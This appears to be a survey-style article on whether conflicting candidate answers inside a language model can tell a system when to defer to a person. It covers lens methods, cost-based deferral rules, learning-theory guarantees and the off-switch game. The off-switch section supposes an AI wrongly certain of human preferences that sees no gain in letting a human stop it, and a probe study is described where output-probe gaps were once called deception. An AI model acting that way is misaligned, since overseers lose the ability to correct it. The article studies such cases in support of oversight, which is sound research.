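# Internal conflict between competing answers as a signal for deferring to humans

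## What internal conflict between answers means

A language model has internal conflict when a single run of the model contains measurable support for two or more incompatible responses at the same time. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its user sees only the resulting tokens. Researchers who look inside often find signs of other answers. For example, a different answer may have ranked first halfway through the computation, or some parts of the network may push towards "I don't know" while others push towards a name. These signs might help decide when a system should hand a question to a person. That decision is usually based on the probability the model gives to its own answer, so internal conflict is useful only if it adds information to that probability. Whether it does depends on what researchers measure, and they use the word "conflict" for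 several different measurements.

### How a transformer reaches an answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, turns each token into a vector (a list of thousands of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each token position, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. Feed-forward blocks, or MLP blocks, work on each position separately, and often supply stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, write the state after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum, leaving aside some rescaling:

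$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are the contributions of the heads and the MLP block in layer $k$. One component can therefore add a push towards "Paris" while another adds a push towards "Rome", and the same vector contains both.

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

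$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model takes its next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. An answer of several tokens needs several runs, which is one reason many experiments use only questions with single-token answers.

### Output confidence and verbal confidence

Output confidence is a model's certainty, measured from its final probabilities. The usual measures are the top probability, $p_{(1)}$; the margin over the runner-up, $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$; and the entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token has the same share. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) lists all three and treats the margin as a sign of competition between the top candidates. The margin therefore already measures competition at the output with little computation,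 and any measure taken from the middle layers has to improve on it. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) computes these scores over a short list of whole answers instead of single tokens.

Verbal confidence is certainty stated in words, such as "I am 90% sure". It can be badly inflated. In one comparison in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average verbal confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above confidence taken from token probabilities. Verbal confidence also reflects more than token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), activations just after the answer explained 38% of the variation in verbal confidence beyond what token probabilities explained. Earlier studies disagree about which kind of confidence is the better guide, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how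 the comparison is set up, even when the answers are identical.

### Reading and changing the internal state

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer, as if the computation stopped there. In the form that Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, use for detecting false answers, it is

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{Norm}(h_\ell))$$

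where Norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output step. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a tool that brings the method to non-experts, give an example from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower: at layer 20, the state at the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. An answer that a researcher can decode from the internal state is a candidate answer, whether or not the model goes on to output it.

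Logit lens readings can mislead because middle layers may not store information in the format that the output step expects. The tuned lens addresses this by adding a trained correction for each layer. Neither lens shows whether later layers use the information it decodes. Still, the readings do contain information that the output lacks. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites experiments in which lens readings exposed facts that the model had been told not to reveal.

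A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A very flexible probe may also learn to compute the property itself. Barez and colleagues describe one check, which is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much accuracy remains.

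A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to stand for one concept. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary:

$$h \approx W_{\text{dec}} \, \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. In *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Harshavardhan (2026) used dictionaries of 16,384 features for vectors of 2,304 numbers, with roughly 70 features active at a time.

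Steering means adding a chosen vector $v$ to the activations $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, and observing how the model's behaviour changes. A consistent change is evidence that the direction has a causal effect, and neither a probe nor a lens can provide such evidence. It does not show how the effect arises, since the added vector may disturb several features at once.

### Four things called conflict

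The simplest kind of internal conflict is between candidate answers. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) uses the logit lens to score a fixed list of possible answers at every layer. One question was what tastes so good that cats ask for it by name. The answer that cats can't ask scored highest at an intermediate layer, but catnip scored highest at the final layer, and several false answers remained well supported throughout. In this kind of conflict, the highest-scoring answer changes, or the top scores are close, at some point before the output.

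A model can also be torn between answering and abstaining, whatever the answer would be. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, separate the tokens that open phrases like "Don't know" from all the rest and subtract the highest logit in the abstaining group from the highest in the other:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

When $\Delta$ is positive, the model leans towards answering, but $\Delta$ by itself is only another output score. To see the conflict, the researchers split $\Delta$ into the contributions of individual heads and MLP blocks, which is possible because the residual stream is additive. On one unanswerable question, late components in Qwen 3.5 4B pushed towards abstaining, but $\Delta$ still finished at +3.25 and the model answered. A $\Delta$ near zero might come from strong contributions that cancel or from contributions that are all weak,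 and $\Delta$ alone cannot distinguish the two.

A knowledge conflict is a clash between a model's sources of information, and it may not produce internal conflict between answers. For example, a document in the prompt may name one chief executive while the training data named another. The taxonomy in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also covers clashes between two passages of the prompt and clashes within the model's own memory. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) explains that clashes within memory come mainly from contradictory training data and show up as different answers to similar questions. If a model copies the answer in a document and gives its remembered answer no measurable support during the run, there is a knowledge conflict but no internal conflict. Experimenters like to set the prompt against the model's memory because they can create the clash on purpose, but they still have to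 measure its effect inside the model.

Finally, a probe's prediction can contradict the model's output. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a model gave high probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its hidden state favoured "no". In their tests on two small, old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the output was sometimes confidently wrong while the probe was merely unsure. Sometimes the probe and the output did well on different sets of questions. Cases where both were confident but only the probe was right, which earlier writers had called deception, were common in only one of the three datasets.

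This fourth measurement needs careful interpretation because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the model's output was not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe's on two of the three datasets. A disagreement between the probe and the output may therefore show only that the probe had training that the output lacked, without any conflict inside the network.

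These measurements may not rise and fall together. On an unanswerable question, the same candidate answer might rank first at every layer while some components strongly promote answering and others strongly promote declining.

### Two questions with the same output confidence

The numbers in this example are invented. A model with 32 layers answers two multiple-choice questions, one about the capital of Peru and one about the capital of Australia. Each question has three options, and a researcher uses the logit lens to track each option's probability from layer to layer.

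| Layer | Peru: Lima | Peru: Cusco | Australia: Canberra | Australia: Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 28 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 32 (output) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The third option has the remaining probability, which is 0.10 at the output in both cases. Lima leads throughout, whereas Sydney leads through layer 28 and then Canberra overtakes it. Yet both questions end with a top probability of 0.70, a margin of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.80 (with natural logarithms). No score computed from the final probabilities can distinguish the two cases, because those probabilities are the same.

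Canberra is the right answer, so the late reversal corrected a common mistake. A rule that sent every reversal to a person would have wasted that person's time here. Since a conflict is not itself an error, its value as a signal for deferring depends on how often the model is wrong when one occurs.

Suppose the model answers 200 questions with this same final distribution, 100 of them steady like the Peru question and 100 reversed late like the Australia question. It gets 85 of the steady ones and 55 of the reversed ones right, for a total of 140 out of 200, or 70%. This matches its output confidence, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these questions, meaning that its stated probabilities agree with how often it is right. Yet it is wrong three times as often on the reversed questions as on the steady ones. If it had got 70 right in each group, the reversals would be just as real, but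 they would not help decide which questions to hand to a human.

### Abstention, deferral and how to score them

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. Deferral, which many papers call escalation, means abstaining and passing the case to a person. In practice, one can happen without the other. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, points out that "indeterminate" may be the correct result of a task, while sending a finished result to a human reviewer is a separate decision.

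Whether to defer also depends on how good the reviewer is. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes research on learning to defer as usually falling back on a human expert whose performance the method models explicitly. Most of this work assumes that the expert is equally reliable at all times, but Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick reject that assumption in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) because people tire. The decision also depends on how serious errors are and how valuable the expert's time is.

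For a system that answers some questions and defers the rest, coverage is the share it answers and risk is the error rate among those answers. If the invented model answers all 200 questions, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 30%. If it defers the 100 late reversals, coverage falls to 50% and risk to 15%. Deferring a random half also cuts coverage to 50% but leaves risk at about 30%, and the final probabilities allow no better choice here. With a graded score, moving the threshold traces a curve of risk against coverage.

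AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If errors are the positive cases, the late-reversal signal in the example has an AUROC of about 0.68, while output confidence has 0.5 because it ties on every pair. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability a model reports would make a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated without changing its AUROC.

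The example was built to make output confidence useless, but real questions are not. We therefore need to examine the evidence with three questions in mind. The first is whether two responses really have support within a single run, so that the conflict is not just an artifact of the instrument used to read it.

It is unclear whether internal conflict adds information beyond output confidence. On 400 factual questions, Harshavardhan predicted whether a model's answers were correct from how far its active features pointed in opposing directions. This gave an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the model's top probability alone. A weaker score can still help if it catches different errors, but showing this requires testing the two together. Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee an advantage either. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that internal measures of correctness clearly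 beat output measures only on questions built around popular misconceptions.

Can a policy that uses conflict to decide when to defer to humans reduce the combined errors of the model and reviewer, keep the reviewer's workload manageable, and still work after someone trains the model on it?

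## Theory: when disagreement should send a case to a person

A system should defer a question when answering it has a higher expected cost than deferring it.

### The cost rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs $C_e$, a review costs $C_r$ and a right answer costs nothing. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $(1-p)C_e$ on average. Deferring to a reviewer who never errs costs $C_r$. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

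$$p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

The rule dates to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition. If a review costs 5 and an error costs 50, the threshold for answering is a 90% chance of being right. A model at 88% should defer, because answering would cost 6 on average. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that a review must cost more than a right answer and less than an error. If reviews cost more than errors, deferring would never lower the average cost.

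Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer is right with probability $r$, deferring costs $C_r + (1-r)C_e$, and the rule becomes

$$p < r - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If reviewers err 4% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86. Deferring now costs 7 instead of 5, since one deferred case in 25 still ends in an error. The cost of a review can also vary with the reviewers' workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same threshold rule but adds the expected cost of lengthening the queue to the cost of each review.

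The rule needs a trustworthy value of $p$. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that Chow worked on the case where the underlying distributions are fully known. A language model supplies only an estimate of $p$. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that $1 - C_r/C_e$ is the single best threshold when the estimate is perfectly calibrated, and that the expected cost rises with the size of any constant bias in the estimate. If a model's confidence is always 0.05 too high, a threshold of 0.90 lets through answers with only a 0.85 chance of being right.

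However, applying the rule doesn't require the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a review is a fifth as bad as an error. Once the probability is known to exceed 0.8, the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. A yes-or-no conflict signal could therefore be enough if it separates cases above the threshold from cases below it.

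### What an extra signal is worth

In a hypothetical set of questions, a model always has an output confidence of 0.85. A researcher detects internal conflict on 40% of the questions. The model is right on 70% of those and 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.85, so it is perfectly calibrated. As before, a review costs 5 and an error costs 50.

| Policy | Cost per question, perfect reviewers | Cost per question, reviewers err 4% of the time |
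|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Defer everything | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Defer only conflicted cases | 3.5 | 4.3 |

Output confidence can't separate these questions, so without the conflict signal the best policy with perfect reviewers is to defer them all, at a cost of 5 per question. With the signal, reviews cost 0.4 × 5 = 2 per question and errors cost 0.6 × 0.05 × 50 = 1.5, for a total of 3.5. The signal saves 1.5 per question, so reading the model's internals is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

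The saving comes from the questions without conflict, which the system would have deferred at a cost of 5 each but can now answer at an expected cost of 2.5. If an error cost only 25, the threshold would be 0.80 and the system would answer everything by default, at a cost of 3.75. Using the signal to send conflicted cases for review would then reduce the cost to 2.75.

A signal can also predict errors and still be worth nothing. Suppose the model is right on 82% of the conflicted questions and 87% of the others. The average is still 0.85, but both groups fall below 0.90, so the cheapest policy is to defer everything with or without the signal. In general, the lowest achievable cost at probability $p$ is

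$$V(p) = \min\{C_r,\ (1-p)C_e\}$$

This function is concave, so splitting questions into groups with different accuracies can lower the average of $V$ but can't raise it. The average falls only if their accuracies lie on opposite sides of the threshold. A good AUROC for conflict is therefore not enough to show that using conflict improves decisions.

All of this assumes that someone knows each group's accuracy. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, the system learns the right answer only for cases that it defers. If it answers every question that shows no conflict, it collects no labels to check whether the 95% figure still holds, and an estimate that starts too high can stay too high. Their algorithm instead uses a lower bound on accuracy at each confidence level, so it defers more while it has few labels.

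### Why the internal state holds at least as much information

The main theoretical reason to look inside the model is that it computes its output from its internal state. Let $Y$ record whether the answer is right, $Z$ the internal state and $O$ the output probabilities. Since $O$ is a function of $Z$, the data-processing inequality of information theory gives

$$I(Y;O) \le I(Y;Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. Anyone who has $Z$ can compute $O$ from it, and can therefore copy any deferral rule that uses $O$. The best rule based on the state can't be worse than the best rule based on the output. The possible gain is the last term in

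$$I(Y;Z) = I(Y;O) + I(Y;Z \mid O)$$

which is the information that the state adds once the output is known. In the example with costs of 5 and 50, confidence alone leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and adding the conflict signal reduces this to 0.52 bits. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived relationships between such remaining uncertainty and the probability of error, including for classifiers that may reject cases. Less uncertainty need not mean lower costs, though, as the 82% and 87% groups show.

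The inequality doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract, because it compares ideal readers who know every relevant probability and can carry out any computation. By the same argument, if a fixed model computes its state from the prompt without randomness, the prompt holds at least as much information about correctness as the state does. Yet it would be odd to conclude that the prompt is the easiest place to look for the model's mistakes.

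The inequality also doesn't rank a conflict score above output confidence, since both are summaries of the state and either may lose more of the relevant information. It is compatible with Harshavardhan's finding that feature conflict predicted correctness less well than the top probability did. The inequality doesn't apply to a vector from a middle layer at one token position, because later attention heads bring in information from other positions before the model produces its output.

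A model's output can contain more information than a single confidence number. The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the model's final vector has entries, so the full list of logits generally determines that vector after its final rescaling. Much of the information is lost when a researcher reduces the list to a top probability or a margin. A fair test of internal conflict should therefore include a predictor trained on the whole output distribution.

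A simple probe can miss information inside a model, and one experiment gives a sense of how much. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand et al., 2026) tested ways to predict whether two small Qwen models could solve a maths problem before they attempted it. A probe reached a macro-F1 score, which averages performance over the "can solve" and "can't solve" classes, of 0.70 to 0.71. Models trained by reinforcement learning to make the prediction themselves reached 0.84 to 0.85. The trained models also wrote out reasoning first, so the gap reflects extra computation as well as better reading of the information already in the model.

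### Guarantees that rest on disagreement

Several results in learning theory justify having a learner abstain when its hypotheses disagree. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses, each of which is a rule for answering every question.

El-Yaniv and Wiener study a learner that has $m$ labelled examples and a class of hypotheses $F$. The learner discards every hypothesis that gets an example wrong, and those left form the version space. On a new case, it answers if all the remaining hypotheses agree and abstains otherwise. El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that the labels contain no noise, that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that the true rule is in $F$. The true rule therefore always survives, so every unanimous answer is right and the error rate on the cases the learner answers is zero.

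No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases. If two surviving hypotheses disagree, the data are compatible with either being true, so any answer might be wrong. For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the coverage is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\left((\ln 2)\,\min\{|F|, |X|\} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs. With 100 hypotheses, at least as many inputs, 1,000 examples and $\delta$ = 0.05, the learner answers at least 92.8% of cases without a single error. They note that this rule is not a threshold on a confidence score, which is the usual practice. For infinite classes the guarantee can collapse: they construct a distribution on which linear classifiers must abstain on everything to be sure of avoiding errors.

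*Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), by the same researchers, drops the assumption that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. Under a technical condition on the errors, a learner that may abstain can match the best hypothesis in the class on the cases it answers, though that hypothesis may itself make errors. The strategy is too hard to compute exactly, so the researchers approximate it.

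*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops the assumption that cases come from a fixed distribution and lets an adversary choose the inputs. Every answer the learner gives must be accurate to within a set tolerance. It may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times, and after each one it sees the right output, possibly with noise. The true rule must again belong to a known class.

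Their simplest algorithm for noise-free labels abstains whenever the surviving hypotheses disagree. It then sees the correct label, which rules out at least one of them, so a class of $|H|$ hypotheses leads to at most $|H| - 1$ abstentions. In their example, one patron of a bar starts fights and another prevents them, and the owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight. Ten patrons make 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner abstains at most 89 times, whereas memorising every group could take 1,024 abstentions. Li and colleagues extend the idea to a set of separate learners. If two give different answers, the system abstains, sees the label and removes any learner that was wrong.

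Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and others apply the idea to agents that act in the world and can ask a mentor. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that holds many models of its environment and keeps just enough of the most probable ones to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across these models is highest. To decide whether to ask, it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor, and defers if the mentor's expected reward under those models exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin.

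They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor while its rate of asking falls to zero. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will also probably never be the first to cause certain kinds of event. The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models, that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that the agent has enough computing power to update all its beliefs.

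Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, make disagreement the direct trigger. Their agent imitates a human demonstrator. For each action $a$ it takes the lowest probability that any of its leading models $\pi$ of the demonstrator gives to that action, and it asks the demonstrator with the probability left over:

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi} \pi(a)$$

Suppose one model gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B 0.1, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The agent takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, and asks a person with the remaining probability of 0.7. If both models give each action 0.5, the lower probabilities add up to 1 and the agent never asks. Averaging the two disagreeing models gives 0.55 and 0.45, which is almost the same as the output when both models give 0.5. This is the clearest theoretical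 case for measuring disagreement separately from output confidence, because nearly equal probabilities can mean either that the models disagree or that they agree several actions are acceptable.

In a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible demonstrators, the agent asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client left. The general guarantee is much weaker because its bound on the sum of the cubed asking probabilities contains the factor $\alpha^{-3}$, where $\alpha$ sets how many models the agent treats as plausible. The simulation used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, which makes that factor $10^{42}$. The theorem also requires the true demonstrator to be in the model class, an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many real contexts. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose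 using this imitator to constrain other agents, but say that the imitator is intractable and that they lack the tools to test the proposal.

Being able to ask for help does not by itself protect an agent from causing a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor would never cause one. They obtain a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a learnable class and that an action which is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Their approach doesn't need a probability for every possible world. In the follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks when its current state is far from relevant earlier queries. This distance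 measures unfamiliarity, and a network could answer an unfamiliar question without any internal conflict.

### Whether layers and features can play the part of hypotheses

A change of answer between a network's layers differs from disagreement between hypotheses in a version space. Each such hypothesis fits every training example, but a logit lens reading at layer 8 comes from an unfinished computation and may be wrong on many questions the full model gets right. El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner would have discarded a hypothesis like that reading. In the previous section's example, Sydney's lead over Canberra at layer 24 is therefore not evidence that a credible rival rule favours Sydney.

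The theory fits features less well, since a feature usually represents a concept rather than an answer to a question. Two features can push in opposite directions as a normal part of reaching the right answer. A head that suppresses "Sydney" helps when the prompt asks for Australia's capital.

Agreement is also less reassuring inside one network. Unanimity is safe in the theorems because they assume that the true rule is in the set, but nothing ensures that any layer has the right answer. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers tend to agree because they read almost the same vector. All the layers also learned from the same data, so a popular misconception there can affect every one.

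Agreement between two readings is less reliable when they share errors. Suppose each reading errs on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions, and 5.9% of the agreed answers are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 84% of questions, and 14.3% of the agreed answers are wrong. If they always err together, they agree on every question, and agreement has no value because the error rate stays at 20%.

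Finally, the theoretical learners ask for help less often over time because the labels they receive rule out wrong hypotheses or shift belief away from them. A deployed model with fixed weights does not learn from deferred cases, so the same question can produce the same conflict again.

Disagreement among separately trained models fits the theory better than conflict within one network. Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a system deferred to its demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough, and its designers found it more robust. But the models in an ensemble may share training data and make the same mistakes. The theorems motivate using conflict within one network as a signal but don't guarantee that it works, so the case for using it has to rest on measured error rates at a given output confidence.

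### Sending the case to whoever is likelier to be right

So far the reviewer's accuracy $r$ has been a single number. In practice a reviewer is good at some questions and bad at others. Research on learning to defer takes this into account, and the cost rule becomes

$$p(x) < r(x) - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

where $x$ is the question. If reviews are free, the case goes to whoever is likelier to be right.

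Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, train a model on the errors of the whole system. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the model passes case $i$ to the decision-maker and 0 if it answers. The training loss is

$$L = \sum_i \left[(1-s_i)\,\ell_i^{\text{model}} + s_i\,\ell_i^{\text{human}}\right]$$

where each $\ell_i$ measures how bad that party's answer is. Older methods charge the same penalty for every rejected case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel prove that this is the special case in which the human's loss never varies. They illustrate the difference with a model that detects melanoma and is poor at recognising a non-pigmented form. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

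The same problem could arise with internal conflict. Suppose the model is right on 70% of conflicted questions and reviewers are right on 75% of them. If a review costs 5 and an error costs 50, answering has an expected cost of 15 per question and deferring 17.5, so the model should answer even though the reviewers are more accurate. This could easily happen if conflict is common on questions where people share the misconception that misled the model. Deferring on conflict therefore requires measuring reviewers' accuracy on the conflicted cases, since their average accuracy may be misleading.

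Madras and colleagues tested simulated decision-makers, including a biased one and one whose accuracy varied between groups, because real decision data were hard to obtain. Learning to defer could make the combined system both more accurate and less biased. Their deferral rule can be a pair of thresholds on the model's score or a separate network that also takes the question as input. A conflict measure could be another input to that network. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) also learn the predictor and the deferral rule together. For a large language model, it is often more practical to leave the model unchanged and learn only when to defer.

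### The off-switch game

A person may also be the right one to decide because only that person knows what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell formalised this idea in 2017 as the off-switch game. A robot can take an action, switch itself off or wait and let a human choose whether the action goes ahead. The action is worth $U$ to the human, who knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Switching off is worth zero. A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth

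$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\ 0)$$

Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance to $U = 10$ and a 40% chance to $U = -10$. Acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6. The advantage of waiting disappears if the robot is certain of the sign of $U$, and it shrinks if the human makes mistakes. Here, if the human chooses wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting.

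The inequality has the same form as the argument for an extra signal, because asking the human brings in information before the decision, but here the information is about what the human wants. Conflict between deleting a folder and keeping it may therefore be a reason to defer, if it reflects doubt about what the user meant. Conflict over whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney gives no reason of this kind, because the answer doesn't depend on the user's preferences. The game also assumes that the robot is trying to maximise the human's $U$. If the robot is wrongly certain that it knows what the human wants, it will calculate that it gains nothing by waiting, and a measure of internal conflict might show nothing unusual.

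## Candidate answers read layer by layer

Lens studies measure conflict between candidate answers, in which a different answer ranks first, or comes close, before the last layer.

### The logit lens and its corrections

In the blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens by applying GPT-2's output step to the state at each of its 48 layers to get a guess at the next token. The early guesses were often wrong but sensible. For example, after "GPT-3, an aut", the leading guess was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". By the middle layers, the model had usually narrowed down the candidates but had not always put them in their final order.

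The method works badly on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M the top reading in more than half the layers was often the word the model had just read rather than a plausible next word. They also measured a bias towards certain words. An unbiased lens would give each word the same average probability over a large body of text as the model's output does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large model from another family differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. A biased lens can show a rival answer that isn't there. If it is biased towards "Sydney" at layer 20, Sydney will score well at that layer whatever the question is.

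The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects each layer with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

They train the correction to match the model's own final output, without using the right answers, so the lens can't learn facts from labels as a probe can. This lens was much less biased than the logit lens. Removing the directions that mattered most to it also tended to change the model's output, which suggests that the lens and the model rely on similar information.

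However, a lens trained to predict the final answer may hide whatever competed with that answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes evidence that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer when the model passes through unspoken intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens, which Barez and colleagues credit to Gurnee and others (2026), avoids this training goal. It multiplies the state by

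$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

before decoding it. This matrix is the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final state $h_L$. Barez and colleagues note that it works best in a middle range of layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Right answers that later layers overwrite

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 language models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, followed by a new case to label. In one condition all the example labels were right, and in another they were all wrong in a consistent way, as if someone had swapped the class names. The researchers used the logit lens to read the model's answer at each layer.

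Accuracy with right and wrong examples was similar in the early layers and split at a "critical layer", usually around layer 13 or 14 for GPT-J. After that layer, accuracy rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. Over 14 tasks with wrong examples, GPT-J was right 47.7% of the time at layer 16 but 37.4% at the output, after adjusting for the model's general preference for some labels. So on at least one question in ten, the right answer ranked first at layer 16 but not at the output.

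Attention heads did most of the overwriting in GPT-J. Switching off the heads after layer 16 raised accuracy to 47.6%, compared with only 38.0% for the MLP blocks after that layer. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to heads that copy the labels of earlier examples. The effect was much smaller in GPT-NeoX, where stopping after layer 32 raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

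When the examples in the prompt were correct, GPT-J's accuracy rose slightly across these late layers, from 64.0% at layer 16 to 65.5% at the output, so the layers aren't harmful in general. The experiment shows that later layers can discard a right answer when the prompt is misleading, but it doesn't measure how often this explains errors on ordinary questions.

### Right and wrong answers follow similar paths

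Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, compared right and wrong answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They applied the tuned lens to five models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families on 11 datasets covering subjects such as science, common sense and reading comprehension. At each layer, they computed probabilities over the answer letters alone. They then averaged the probability of the model's final choice at each layer, separately for questions it got right and wrong.

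In each model, the average probability of the chosen letter jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. After the jump, it stayed somewhat lower for wrong answers, but output confidence would also reflect much of that difference.

Kim and colleagues also measured prediction depth, the layer from which the model's top answer stays the same through the final layer. In the earlier invented example, Lima has a prediction depth of 8 or less, while Canberra's is at least 29 because Sydney still leads at layer 28. If conflict delays commitment and is associated with error, wrong answers should have greater depth. They report that 97% of the correlations between error and depth were positive, but that 80% were below 0.3. Of the 85 correlations they list, however, 81 (95%) are positive and 58 (68%) are below 0.3. The highest is 0.48 and the lowest is −0.17.

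A correlation of 0.3 isn't negligible, since it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67 if half the answers are wrong and depth follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers. But the study doesn't test whether depth helps predict errors once the final probability is known. Detectors such as TriLens use more information from the layers than a single depth, so this result doesn't settle how well lens readings can predict errors.

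The researchers suggest that more competent models may adapt more to uncertainty, but the evidence is thin. In two of the five models, the gap in depth between wrong and right answers was significantly larger on datasets where the model did better. This trend narrowly missed significance in a third model and was not significant in the two larger models.

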